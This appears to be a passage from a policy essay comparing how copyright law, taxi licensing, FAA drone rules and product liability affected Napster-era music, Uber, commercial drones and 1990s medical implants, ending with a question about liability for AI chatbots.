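The European half of the study is weaker still. French and German courts had ruled against online video recorders, and Lerner and Rafert estimate that this cost French cloud firms $2.0 million a quarter and German ones $0.5 million. An earlier version put the losses at $4.6 million and $2.8 million, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Study Finds EU Copyright Law Harms Investment In Cloud Computing* (2012). But the data contain no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before the rulings, so investment could not have fallen. The estimated losses mean only that these countries gained less than the rest of the European Union did.

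The first version, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud* (Lerner, 2011), had the same range of $728 million to $1.3 billion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members included Google and Microsoft, paid for it, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). The 2015 version lists the association and Harvard Business School among its funders. Google also financed *The Impact of Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment* (Le Merle, Sharma and colleagues, 2011), a survey of 189 individual investors on the same subject. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge they cannot say whether society gained overall, because they could not observe investment by large companies or the effect on new creative work.

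Their study makes it more believable that the Napster ruling scared investors away from music, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, because it covers a different industry and a ruling that removed a risk instead of creating one.

### When licensed music arrived

Licensed services appeared soon after Napster's shutdown. Rhapsody, which offered unlimited listening for a monthly fee, opened five months later, in December 2001. Apple's iTunes store followed in April 2003 and sold ten billion downloads in seven years. Roxio reopened Napster as a paid service in October 2003, with licences for 500,000 songs.

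Independent services that needed both venture money and the labels' consent may well have been delayed. One of Carrier's interviewees said his company had been "Spotify five years ago". Estimates of the delay rest on recollections like his, and the labels had other reasons to be slow. They regarded record shops as their customers, often did not know who owned the rights to older recordings, and at first wanted to charge $3.25 a song. Some delay is likely, but the evidence does not show how much of it was due to copyright law rather than the share crash or the labels' own caution.

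The injunction may have had more influence on who sold the music. Mass Law Blog argues that it cleared the way for Apple, whose iPod had benefited from the songs people had already copied for free. Apple could negotiate with the major labels from a stronger position than any start-up facing a copyright suit.

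## Ride-hailing and taxi licensing

Record companies could close Napster with one lawsuit because federal copyright law applies everywhere in the United States. Taxi law is mostly local, so a company that met resistance in one city could keep growing in others. Uber, Lyft and other ride-hailing companies run phone apps that match passengers with nearby drivers and keep a percentage of each fare. They defied taxi rules in much of the United States until officials and legislators wrote easier ones for them. In Germany, Denmark and Hungary, the old rules or stricter versions of them forced Uber to stop using unlicensed drivers.

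### Why cities licensed taxis

Taxi licensing is a permission rule. In Barcelona, for example, a Catalan law of 2003 requires a licence for every vehicle that works as a taxi. Most cities also set fares and check drivers and cars in advance, because people who hail a cab in the street cannot easily compare prices or find out whether the driver is safe.

Many cities also capped the number of taxis. New York did so in 1937, after unemployed people took up cab driving during the Depression and drivers' earnings collapsed. Each licence was a metal plate, called a medallion, fixed to the car's bonnet, and its owner could sell or lease it. In 2014 the city had about 13,600 yellow cabs, roughly the number it had allowed in 1937. Medallion owners gained from the scarcity, so they had a strong reason to oppose new licences.

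The same scarcity gave ride-hailing companies an opportunity. Supporters in San Francisco said the companies made up for a shortage of taxis, the Associated Press reported in *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013).

### California makes a new category

Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, with an app that summoned licensed limousines. That October the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousines, and the city's transport agency ordered the company to stop because it had neither a taxi licence nor a carrier's permit. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

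In 2012 Lyft and SideCar began letting people carry passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same through UberX. The commission sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations. In 2013 it reached settlements that let them operate while it decided what rules should apply.

The companies argued they did not fit the old categories. Cities regulated taxis, and the commission regulated "charter-party carriers", such as limousines that customers book in advance. Uber told the commission that it was not such a carrier and that a recent state law exempted internet-based services. SideCar claimed an exemption meant for people who share a journey. Luxor Cab, a taxi firm, replied that a new way of hailing a car did not change the nature of the business.

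The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) agreed with Luxor that the old law applied, but did not impose the old rules. The commission instead used its authority under that law to create a new kind of charter-party carrier, the "transportation network company". This legalised services the commission had cited less than a year before. Each company needs a permit, but its drivers do not. The company must check drivers' criminal records, train them, ban drugs and alcohol, and carry insurance. The commission did not cap the number of cars or set fares. Hansu Kim, president of a San Francisco cab company, told the commissioners that ride-hailing was a commercial business backed by venture capital and that commercial rules should apply to it.

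Other states passed statutes, beginning with Colorado in 2014. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2017) counted 43 states with such laws on 1 March 2017. The institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation* puts the total at 48, plus the District of Columbia, by that June. Mobility Lab, a transport research group, reports that by August 2017 state law explicitly barred local ride-hailing rules in 33 states and partly barred them in seven more.

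In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a city rule requiring drivers to give fingerprints for background checks, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left, then came back a year later after the state legislature cancelled every local ride-hailing rule in Texas.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Uber's success was partly planned. Barry and Pollman (2016) use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for starting a business whose plan depends heavily on changing the law. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal and profitable, but a regulatory entrepreneur starts operating while the law is unclear or hostile, and argues that legislators cannot have meant to cover something that did not yet exist. Edison's company made the same argument about the telephone and lost. Uber only needed the argument to stay plausible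 while it grew.

Uber wanted to grow large enough that banning it would be politically difficult. It cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and paid drivers the difference. A member of the California State Assembly who had sponsored a bill to regulate Uber said the company wanted to become "the bully you didn't want to mess with".

Uber then got its customers to lobby for it. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop, Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of users emailed him within days, and Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which consistently showed a predicted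 25-minute wait under his plan and directed users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the proposal. New York froze new licences for hire cars in 2018, but by then the city had more than 100,000 hire cars, up from about 63,000 in 2015.

Uber often paid the fines that authorities imposed. In Paris, it covered its drivers' fines and kept advertising on the radio. In Vienna, where a court had banned the app, it ran up €680,000 in fines and continued the service, according to Taxi Times, a trade paper. That was a small sum for a company that investors had valued at more than $60 billion.

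From 2014 Uber also used a program called Greyball to avoid inspectors. Staff identified accounts that seemed to belong to officials from clues such as a credit card tied to a police credit union or a phone that often opened the app near government offices. Those users saw imaginary cars on the map, or none at all. In late 2014, inspectors in Portland, Oregon, tried to book rides as evidence but could not get any. The *New York Times* exposed Greyball in March 2017, and Uber promised within days to stop using it against regulators. Portland opened an investigation into Uber and Lyft that year, and Mobility Lab reports that the affair effectively sank a bill to legalise ride-hailing across Oregon, a failure it calls an outlier.

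Barry and Pollman argue that the strategy suits a business that can add users quickly, communicates with them often, and appeals to both rich and poor. Chatbots fit that description well, and the AI industry already campaigns for friendlier law. The strategy works better when the penalty is a fine than when it is prison. Mobile payment companies have been more cautious because some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business. The strategy also works better against local law than national law, because a company can choose where to fight first and can survive some defeats. It works better on politicians than on judges. Napster and the television service Aereo both failed while fighting national copyright law in federal courts, where petitions have little influence.

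These conditions are based on well-known companies, and nobody has counted the firms that tried the same thing and disappeared early. Scholars also disagree about how much power the customers had. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe a contest between elites in which Uber mobilised riders and drivers who had little independent influence. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) more hopefully finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in such conduct.

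### What a New York medallion was worth

Medallion prices roughly measure what the old rule was worth to the people it protected. An individual New York medallion sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and for less than $200,000 by 2018. At those prices, the total value of the city's medallions fell from about $13.6 billion to under $3 billion.

Uber got around New York's cap on taxi medallions without breaking it. Only medallion cabs could pick up people who hailed them in the street, but the city did not limit the number of cars that customers booked in advance, and Uber's drivers there held city licences for booked trips. Once an app could bring a booked car in a few minutes, the exclusive right to street hails was worth much less. The cap lost most of its effect, though drivers and vehicles still had to pass checks.

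Uber also caused only part of the fall in medallion prices, because some of it was the end of a lending bubble. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation found that brokers and lenders had pushed the price up from about $200,000 in 2002 while drivers' incomes barely rose. In 2018 the price was back to roughly its 2002 level. But it kept falling, to less than $100,000 by 2021, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy near the peak were ruined.

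### German courts and UberPop

UberPop was Uber's European service in which private drivers used their own cars. In Germany the main challenge came from a competitor, the taxi group Taxi Deutschland, which sued in Frankfurt under unfair competition law. That law lets a business sue a rival that gains an advantage by breaking the rules of the trade.

The court issued a temporary nationwide ban in late summer 2014. According to Fortune (2014), Uber's directors in Germany risked fines of up to €250,000 and six months in jail if they defied it. Uber appealed, kept operating, and said it would "look after" any drivers who were fined. A few weeks later the court lifted the ban. It still considered the service illegal, but *German court bans Uber's ridesharing service* (2015) reports that the court saw no need for an emergency order.

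On 18 March 2015, after a full hearing, the same court banned UberPop throughout Germany and set a fine of €250,000 for each violation. It also issued an injunction against an individual driver in a case brought by a Frankfurt taxi operator, according to Taxi Times. UberPop disappeared from Germany. In June 2016 the European Commission warned member states against using decades-old laws to ban the "sharing economy", but a higher court upheld the German ban a week later, Fortune (2016) reported.

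Uber stayed in Germany by working through hire-car firms, whose drivers hold a licence to carry passengers. German law does not cap the number of hire cars, as cities do with taxis, but customers must book through the firm's office and the car must generally return to base between jobs. Uber's limousine service, Uber Black, broke the booking rule because the app sent bookings straight to drivers, as a Eurofound summary of the case explains. Germany's highest civil court ruled against Uber Black in December 2018, but the service had been off the road since 2014 and Uber was selling newer services that the judgment did not cover.

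In December 2019 the Frankfurt court ruled against the hire-car arrangement too. JURIST's *Germany court bans Uber over anti-competitive practices* (2019) called this a nationwide ban, but Uber kept arranging rides because the judgment was open to appeal, as the taxi group's lawyer told the trade's national association. In 2026 Germany's highest civil court sided with a Cologne taxi dispatcher in a case about the duty to return to base, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Urteil mit Strahlkraft*. Munich introduced minimum fares for Uber and its rival Bolt that July, and Abendzeitung's *Münchner Mindestpreise für Uber und Co. rechtswidrig?* (2026) reports that a court granted urgent applications against the fares in October. German law ended UberPop within about a year, but legal efforts to constrain the service that replaced it have continued for more than a decade.

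### The Elite Taxi judgment

Uber's best legal defence in Europe was that it sold software. EU law lets a country restrict an online service based in another member state only on narrow grounds, such as public health or security, and Uber ran its European business from the Netherlands. If the app was only an online service, taxi licensing might not apply to it.

Elite Taxi, a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, sued Uber for unfair competition in October 2014, and the Spanish court asked the EU's highest court how to classify the company. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an app which merely connects drivers with passengers would in principle be an online service. But it held that Uber was providing transport, which each member state could regulate. The court's press release, *The service provided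 by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers* (2017), explains that neither drivers nor passengers could manage without the app and that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions in which drivers worked.

The judgment mattered because it meant national taxi laws no longer had to satisfy EU rules on online services. If Uber had won, it could have reopened many of the cases it had lost. The judgment itself shut down very little of Uber's business. Uber had already stopped UberPop in Spain after a Madrid judge's order in December 2014, and had returned in 2016 with licensed hire cars.

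### Denmark and Hungary

Uber arrived in Copenhagen and Budapest in late 2014. The old licensing rules put pressure on the company in both countries, but it withdrew only after new statutes passed, so existing law only partly explains its exit.

Denmark passed a taxi law in early 2017 that phased out the cap on licences but required every taxi to have a meter, seat sensors and a camera. Private cars had none of these, and Uber closed its Danish service on 18 April 2017. Uber said it had about 2,000 drivers and 300,000 riders in Denmark. Danish prosecutors also pursued individual drivers, using trip records from the Dutch tax authorities. In 2018 the Danish Supreme Court fined one driver nearly half a million kroner.

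Hungary passed a law in June 2016 that let the authorities block online access to unlicensed dispatch services, and Uber left the country that July.

Uber stayed out of Budapest and Copenhagen for about eight years each. It returned to Budapest in 2024 through Főtaxi, an established taxi company whose cars charge the city's fixed fares, and to Copenhagen in early 2025 using licensed taxis. In May 2025 it bought Dantaxi, Denmark's largest taxi company, which has about 1,900 cabs (Elkjær, 2026, *Usædvanlig sag tvinger Uber til frasalg i Danmark*). *Uber skal frasælge del af Dantaxi efter indgriben fra myndighed* (B.T., 2026) reports that the competition authority made Uber agree to sell one of Dantaxi's two dispatch offices because it was concerned that one company would dominate the market and raise fares.

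The two countries kept out unlicensed drivers, but their old rules allowed the technology. Uber's Estonian rival Taxify, now called Bolt, was dispatching licensed cabs in Budapest while Uber was away.

### Why the old rules held in some places

The clearest difference between the United States and Germany is who could enforce the rules. American taxi companies mostly depended on officials, who answered to politicians whom Uber's customers could pressure. The courts gave them little help. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Chicago taxi owners over the city's lighter rules for ride-hailing. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a licence to work in a market does not include a right to be free from competition there. In Germany, taxi firms could go directly to a court, which had to decide the case whether or not Uber was popular.

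It also mattered whom the law punished, though the evidence is less clear. California cited the companies, which could easily afford $20,000. In France, Uber paid drivers' fines for months, but it suspended UberPop four days after police arrested two of its managers on 29 June 2015. That supports Barry and Pollman's view that the risk of prison deters executives, but only when the risk is believable, since Uber had kept operating in Frankfurt despite the threat of jail. The evidence from Denmark is weaker. Danish courts had begun convicting drivers before Uber left, but Uber blamed its exit on new equipment rules, and the heaviest fines came afterwards.

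The number of users before enforcement explains less than the "too big to ban" theory suggests. Uber closed in Denmark after more than two years, when about one Dane in nineteen was a rider. In Virginia, some lobbyists and a few hundred emails to one official were enough to keep it operating.

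## Drones and aviation law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying throughout the United States, so a business that wanted to sell photographs taken from a drone, an aircraft with no pilot on board, could not move to a friendlier city as Uber could. Between 2007 and 2014 the FAA treated almost every commercial flight by a small drone as illegal, and it did not open commercial drone flying to everyone until 2016. Its authority came from a definition that Congress wrote in 1958.

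The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 defined an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight in the air. The FAA's regulations define it as a device "used or intended to be used for flight in the air". Neither definition mentions a pilot. Congress plainly meant to cover future machines, as Parliament had with the telegraph, but it had no view about small helicopters with cameras. Because the definitions covered them anyway, anyone who flew one for business needed an airworthiness certificate, as the operator of a passenger plane did.

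### From voluntary guidance to a ban

For years the FAA did not apply these rules to small unmanned aircraft. In June 1981 it issued *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*, a single page of voluntary advice for hobbyists. It encouraged them to fly below 400 feet, keep well away from populated areas and give way to full-size aircraft.

By 2007 the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had greatly increased demand for military drones, and some 50 American companies, universities and government bodies were working on about 155 designs. Some people had also begun to sell drone flights, believing that the 1981 guidance covered them. In February that year the FAA responded with a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Under the notice, nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority", which made this a permission rule. Government bodies could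 apply for a certificate for each operation, and hobbyists could still rely on the 1981 guidance. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, but the FAA was then issuing only experimental ones for drones. It had issued five, and their holders could not fly for payment.

The notice therefore separated paid flights from unpaid ones, a distinction that has little to do with danger. A hobbyist could film a field from 300 feet, but a photographer who was paid for the same flight with the same drone broke the policy.

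The FAA presented all this as a clarification of existing policy, so it skipped the published proposal and public comment that a new regulation normally requires. Private pilots were pleased. AOPA's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007) reports that the association had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of the airspace its members used. The FAA also promised to study a more lightly regulated category for drones that were small, slow and within the operator's sight, but took nine and a half years to bring one into force.

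### The Pirker case

Raphael Pirker, a Swiss citizen whose Hong Kong company sold drones, flew a small one over the University of Virginia on 17 October 2011. He was being paid for photographs and video of the campus and its medical centre. The FAA alleged that he flew through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at someone on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000, its first fine of this kind. It charged him with operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly, not with flying for money.

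Pirker argued that his machine was a model aircraft and so not subject to the regulations on aircraft. On 6 March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed and dismissed the case. He reasoned that the FAA had set model aircraft apart since 1981, and that its reading of "aircraft" would make anyone who threw a paper plane subject to aviation regulations. Geraghty had ruled on only one regulation and one pilot, and the FAA had appealed, so Phillips (2015), in *Drone Pilot Who Ruined the FAA's 2014 Has Settled His Case*, overstates the effect in recalling that commercial drones were "completely legal and entirely unregulated" for some months afterwards.

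The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears such appeals, reversed the judge that November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The board found the definitions "as broad as they are clear", with no exception for models or for machines without a pilot. It noted that the FAA already counted kites, unmanned rockets and unmanned balloons as aircraft and regulated them under separate rules. The FAA could choose not to pursue hobbyists, but the law still covered their machines. The board accepted that drones were mostly science fiction in 1958 and thought Congress had shown foresight.

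The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but he settled before it took place, paying $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting guilt (Insurance Journal, 2015). The board had declined to consider anything beyond the meaning of "aircraft", so the case never decided whether the FAA could forbid paid flights by publishing a notice.

### Exemptions, then a general rule

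Congress had already given the FAA a way to relax the ban. Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 let the agency exempt low-risk drones one applicant at a time while it wrote general rules. The FAA granted the first commercial exemptions in September 2014.

Even with an exemption, an operator still had to be a certified pilot of crewed aircraft, according to GPS World. Until March 2015, a holder also needed separate authorisation before each flight, according to a Bard College study of the exemptions. The FAA then dropped that requirement for most flights under 200 feet and away from airports, and began approving exemptions faster. It granted 178 in April 2015, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined, but still had several thousand petitions waiting. By April 2016, businesses had filed more than 15,000 petitions and the FAA had approved over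 4,600, General Aviation News (2016) reported. Most of the early exemptions covered aerial photography, and many covered property sales or inspections.

The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016 and applies to drones under 55 pounds. Operators who stayed within its limits no longer needed an airworthiness certificate, an exemption or an individual authorisation, according to *FAA Issues Major New Rules Permitting Commercial Use of Drones* (2016), a briefing by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. Pilots had to pass a knowledge test, and more than 90 per cent of candidates did.

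The table tracks the permissions the FAA issued. The August 2015 figure comes from Transport Topics' *US Lags Behind Canada, France in Use of Commercial Drones*, the 2017 figure from McNabb (2018), and the 2025 figure from an FAA forecast published in 2026.

| Date | Type of permission | Number issued |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Experimental certificate (no paid flights) | 5 |
| August 2015 | Business exemption | 1,201 |
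| April 2016 | Business exemption | More than 4,600 |
| December 2017 | Remote pilot certificate | 73,673 |
| December 2025 | Remote pilot certificate | 493,396 |

The complete list of exemptions, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, has 5,541 entries. In the sixteen months after the rule took effect, the FAA certified about thirteen times that many pilots. The numbers are not directly comparable, because a company with one exemption could employ several pilots, and some certified pilots never fly for work. In the FAA's survey for 2025, about 27 per cent of operators registered under Part 107 had flown only for recreation. But these differences are too small to explain the increase, which came within months of the change in the law. Many people evidently wanted to fly commercially and had been waiting for an easier way to do it legally.

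### What the ban did not slow

Hobby flying grew throughout this period. The 2012 Act included a special rule protecting model aircraft, and by early 2015 a small camera drone could cost less than $1,000. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register, but a court overturned the requirement in 2017 and Congress had to restore it. The number of registered drones reached one million soon after December 2017, and hobbyists operated 878,000 of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

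Military drones were also unaffected. The armed forces already had more than 700 unmanned aircraft in Iraq when the FAA published its notice, and government bodies could still get permission to fly drones in the United States through a separate process.

The ban also did not hold back manufacturers in China, which the FAA estimates now controls roughly 90 per cent of the world's commercial drone market. Space Daily reported in 2015 that critics blamed the restrictions for undermining American competitiveness. American firms may have lost some early business customers because of the ban, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. American hobbyists, who made up most of the market, could buy drones throughout the ban, and most American manufacturers still depend on Chinese suppliers for batteries, motors and flight controllers.

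### Did the law or the technology set the pace?

Commercial drones may not have been ready in 2007, and might have been rare whatever the FAA did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that both technological and regulatory problems stood in the way of routine drone flights, and that solving them could take a decade or longer.

That report covered drones of every size, including large ones sharing the sky with airliners. A light drone that stays low and within its pilot's sight is a much simpler problem, as the FAA recognised in 2007 when it proposed a separate category. The best evidence is that hobbyists were flying similar machines in great numbers before 2016, so the law was the main thing stopping a wedding photographer from doing the same for money.

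Other countries allowed commercial drone flights sooner than the United States. UAS Vision's *GAO Report Outlines Challenges for UAS in National Airspace* notes that farmers in Japan were already using drones to spread fertiliser. In December 2014, GAO testified that a study had found Japan, Australia, Britain and Canada ahead of the United States in regulating commercial drones. By then, Australia had issued 180 operating certificates to businesses, and Canada had recently stopped requiring special approval for commercial drones of up to 25 kilograms. The FAA granted fewer than 60 exemptions between November 2014 and March 2015, though the United States had about fourteen times as many people as Australia.

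In July 2015, GAO reported that Canada and France allowed more commercial drone flights than the United States. But GAO compared the United States with four countries chosen partly because they had rules for commercial drones, so the comparison cannot show how far the United States lagged behind the world in general. Counts of certificates also don't measure how much flying took place. The gap also closed quickly. By August 2015, the FAA had granted 1,201 exemptions, and its proposed general rule was similar to the restrictions in other countries.

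The ban probably made little difference in its first few years, when capable machines were expensive and few people wanted to hire one. By 2011 and 2012, Pirker and others were finding paying customers. The law was probably the main obstacle from then until exemptions became common in 2015, or until the general rule in 2016 for those who could not get an exemption. The ban therefore probably delayed small commercial drones in the United States by three to five years.

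Demand now limits this part of the market. The FAA reports that new commercial registrations fell from about 11,300 a month in 2024 to 10,500 in 2025. The hobby register shrank by about 2,900 people a month in 2025, which the agency links to higher prices and the end of a pandemic craze.

### Why the ban lasted

California legalised ride-hailing three years after Uber launched there, while the FAA kept its ban on commercial drones for seven and a half years before granting the first exemptions. The drone ban lasted longer partly because companies could not play one authority off against another. They could test abroad, but to sell in the United States they had to persuade the FAA or Congress.

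The FAA's caution was also easier to defend than a cap on taxis, which raised the income of existing licence holders. In 2014 a drone nearly hit a New York police helicopter, and another came dangerously close to a regional jet over Florida. Private pilots had an interest in keeping the sky clear, but so did passengers.

Drone companies also sold to cautious customers. SkyPan International took aerial photographs for corporate clients such as the bank Wells Fargo, and a bank has more reason than a taxi passenger to ask whether its supplier is operating legally. In 2015 the FAA proposed to fine the company about $2 million for unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014, and in January 2017 SkyPan settled for $200,000 (Vanian, 2017, *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*). Fear of liability is hard to measure directly, but businesses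 filed more than 15,000 petitions even though they could have flown without asking and the FAA had so far fined few people. Nobody knows how many others flew illegally without being noticed.

The drone industry also had no large group of users to mobilise, whereas Uber could put a petition in front of every rider in New York. Drone companies' customers were mostly estate agents, builders and film-makers. Hobbyists might have written to legislators in large numbers, but they already had what they wanted. The exemptions probably weakened opposition further, because a company such as Motorola Solutions had less reason to fight the ban once it had one.

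### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The 2016 rule kept a principle from crewed aviation, where pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. A drone's pilot, or a chain of observers, must keep it in view for the whole flight, and flying further requires a waiver from the FAA. This matters little for photographing a house, but *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that after a disaster the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. The limit also makes package delivery difficult. The FAA has approved some longer flights individually, and its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with the certificate that charter airlines need.

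On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this system. It would allow routine low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight for purposes such as delivery, farming and inspecting infrastructure, though not for carrying people, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. In 2024 Congress had given the FAA four months to publish the proposal, and the agency was almost a year late. In June 2025 President Trump had ordered the FAA to issue the final rule by 1 February 2026, and it missed that deadline too.

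DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, blames the delay on a dispute over which aircraft must give way. Under the 1981 guidance, hobbyists were supposed to yield to full-size aircraft. The proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position electronically to yield to a drone, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on the question in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

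The FAA sent its final version of the Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still going on as of 3 December, four days before the deadline set by the 2024 Act. The 2016 limit stays in force until the rule is final.

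Drones over 55 pounds still need individual exemptions under the successor to the 2012 provision. The FAA reports that fewer operators are applying, perhaps because they expect permanent rules soon. But registrations of these large drones rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so companies are still acquiring them.

The objection about immature technology is stronger for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight than it was for small drones within sight. A drone that its pilot cannot see needs another way to detect other aircraft, and no group like the hobbyists has shown that thousands of people can already fly this way safely. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 expect the new rule to be only the start of the work needed to reach commercial scale.

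## Product liability: medical implants in the 1990s, AI chatbots now

Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay when a defective product injures someone. Unlike the aviation rules that let officials stop a drone business before its first paid flight, it applies only after someone is hurt and sues. It therefore slows a technology mainly when companies fear the cost of being sued. The best-measured example is American medical implants in the 1990s, when suppliers left the market even though the law mostly favored them.

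### DuPont and the jaw implant

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved Vitek's implant in 1983, and oral surgeons liked it. Several years later surgeons began to find implants breaking up and the bone around them wasting away. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a plastic.

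*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 suits against DuPont in more than 40 states. Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Around the same time, people with silicone breast implants sued silicone suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

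American courts generally hold that a company selling an ordinary material is not liable for a device that someone else makes from it, unless the material itself is defective. DuPont had relied on that protection since the 1950s, but it had to go to court to use it, and implants were worth almost nothing to the big chemical firms. One industry report put their value to plastics makers at 0.005 per cent of revenue from other industries.

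In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier that expects a moderate loss from lawsuits on each sale raises its price to pass on half of that loss. If the expected loss exceeds the most that any buyer would pay, the supplier leaves the market. DuPont left, announcing in a letter to customers of 15 January 1993 (reprinted by Galasso and Luo) "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants" and setting a deadline of January 1994. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

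### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect on new implants, Galasso and Luo counted the 46,645 US medical device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995. The patent office sorts these into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. They used a program to search the patents' text for words such as "hip" and "implantable", and classed a category as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents matched. They then compared implants with other medical devices before and after 1990, using the difference-in-differences method that Lerner and Rafert applied to cloud investment. They left out jaw and breast implants because inventors might have abandoned those regardless of what the suppliers did.

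After 1990, each implant category produced about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have produced if implants had kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36 per cent. The gap opened in 1990 and was four times as wide by 1995, which is consistent with suppliers leaving one after another. In the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022) also found a large fall in implant patents and no significant effect on patents for the plastics themselves.

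Two checks count against the possibility that implant patents fell because patients lost confidence in implants of every kind, or because implant makers feared lawsuits of their own. Hospitals carried out as many implant operations as before, relative to other procedures. And American firms' implant patents fell much more than those of foreign firms, which sold in the same American market but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The size of the fall is less certain. Galasso and Luo estimated a drop of about half when they used applications to the FDA instead of patents, but that figure is based on far fewer devices.

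Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. In the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, Congress explained that courts had "very rarely" held suppliers liable, but suppliers had stopped selling anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. Under the act, a supplier that had no part in designing, testing or making an implant can get a suit dismissed early, provided its material was not defective. The act does not cover claims over silicone gel in breast implants.

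Implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. It never rose above that level to make up for the earlier shortfall, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the inventions were lost rather than delayed. Implant makers had also found other suppliers by then, which may explain part of the recovery. Although DuPont kept winning the lawsuits, they had held back implant invention for about twelve years.

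Congress had already limited liability for small aircraft in 1994, when it barred most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. American output fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. GAO called the 1994 law the biggest contributor to the recovery but also credited a strong economy. Liability probably explains only part of the collapse, since output had already dropped below 2,700 by 1983.

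### Why implants may be unusual

Most research does not find that liability discourages invention. A study of large American firms found that those paying more for liability insurance also spent more on research, perhaps because the fear of lawsuits encourages safer designs.

Galasso and Luo (2024) found a milder effect on firms sued over their own products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* covers 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, including 37 mass litigations and more than 215,000 individual cases. During a litigation, which usually lasted about seven years, a defendant introduced new products in the disputed category about 40 per cent less often. The rate recovered soon afterwards. The defendant's product introductions in other categories did not slow, its patenting did not fall, and the devices it introduced after the litigation caused fewer and less serious injuries.

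The implant suppliers behaved differently because they could drop their risky customers and lose almost nothing. Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI, since many AI start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. A frontier developer that sells access to its model for someone else's therapy app is in roughly DuPont's position and could cut the app off. But the developer's main business is its own chatbot, and AI chip makers earn far too much from frontier developers to drop them. Liability is therefore likely to push out small firms and marginal uses long before it affects the leading models.

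### Is a chatbot a product?

Whether a chatbot counts as a product affects what an injured person must prove. Under strict product liability, which most American states apply in some form, a claimant can win by showing that a product was defective and caused the injury. A negligence claim also requires proof that the company was careless. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods and have been reluctant to apply it to information.

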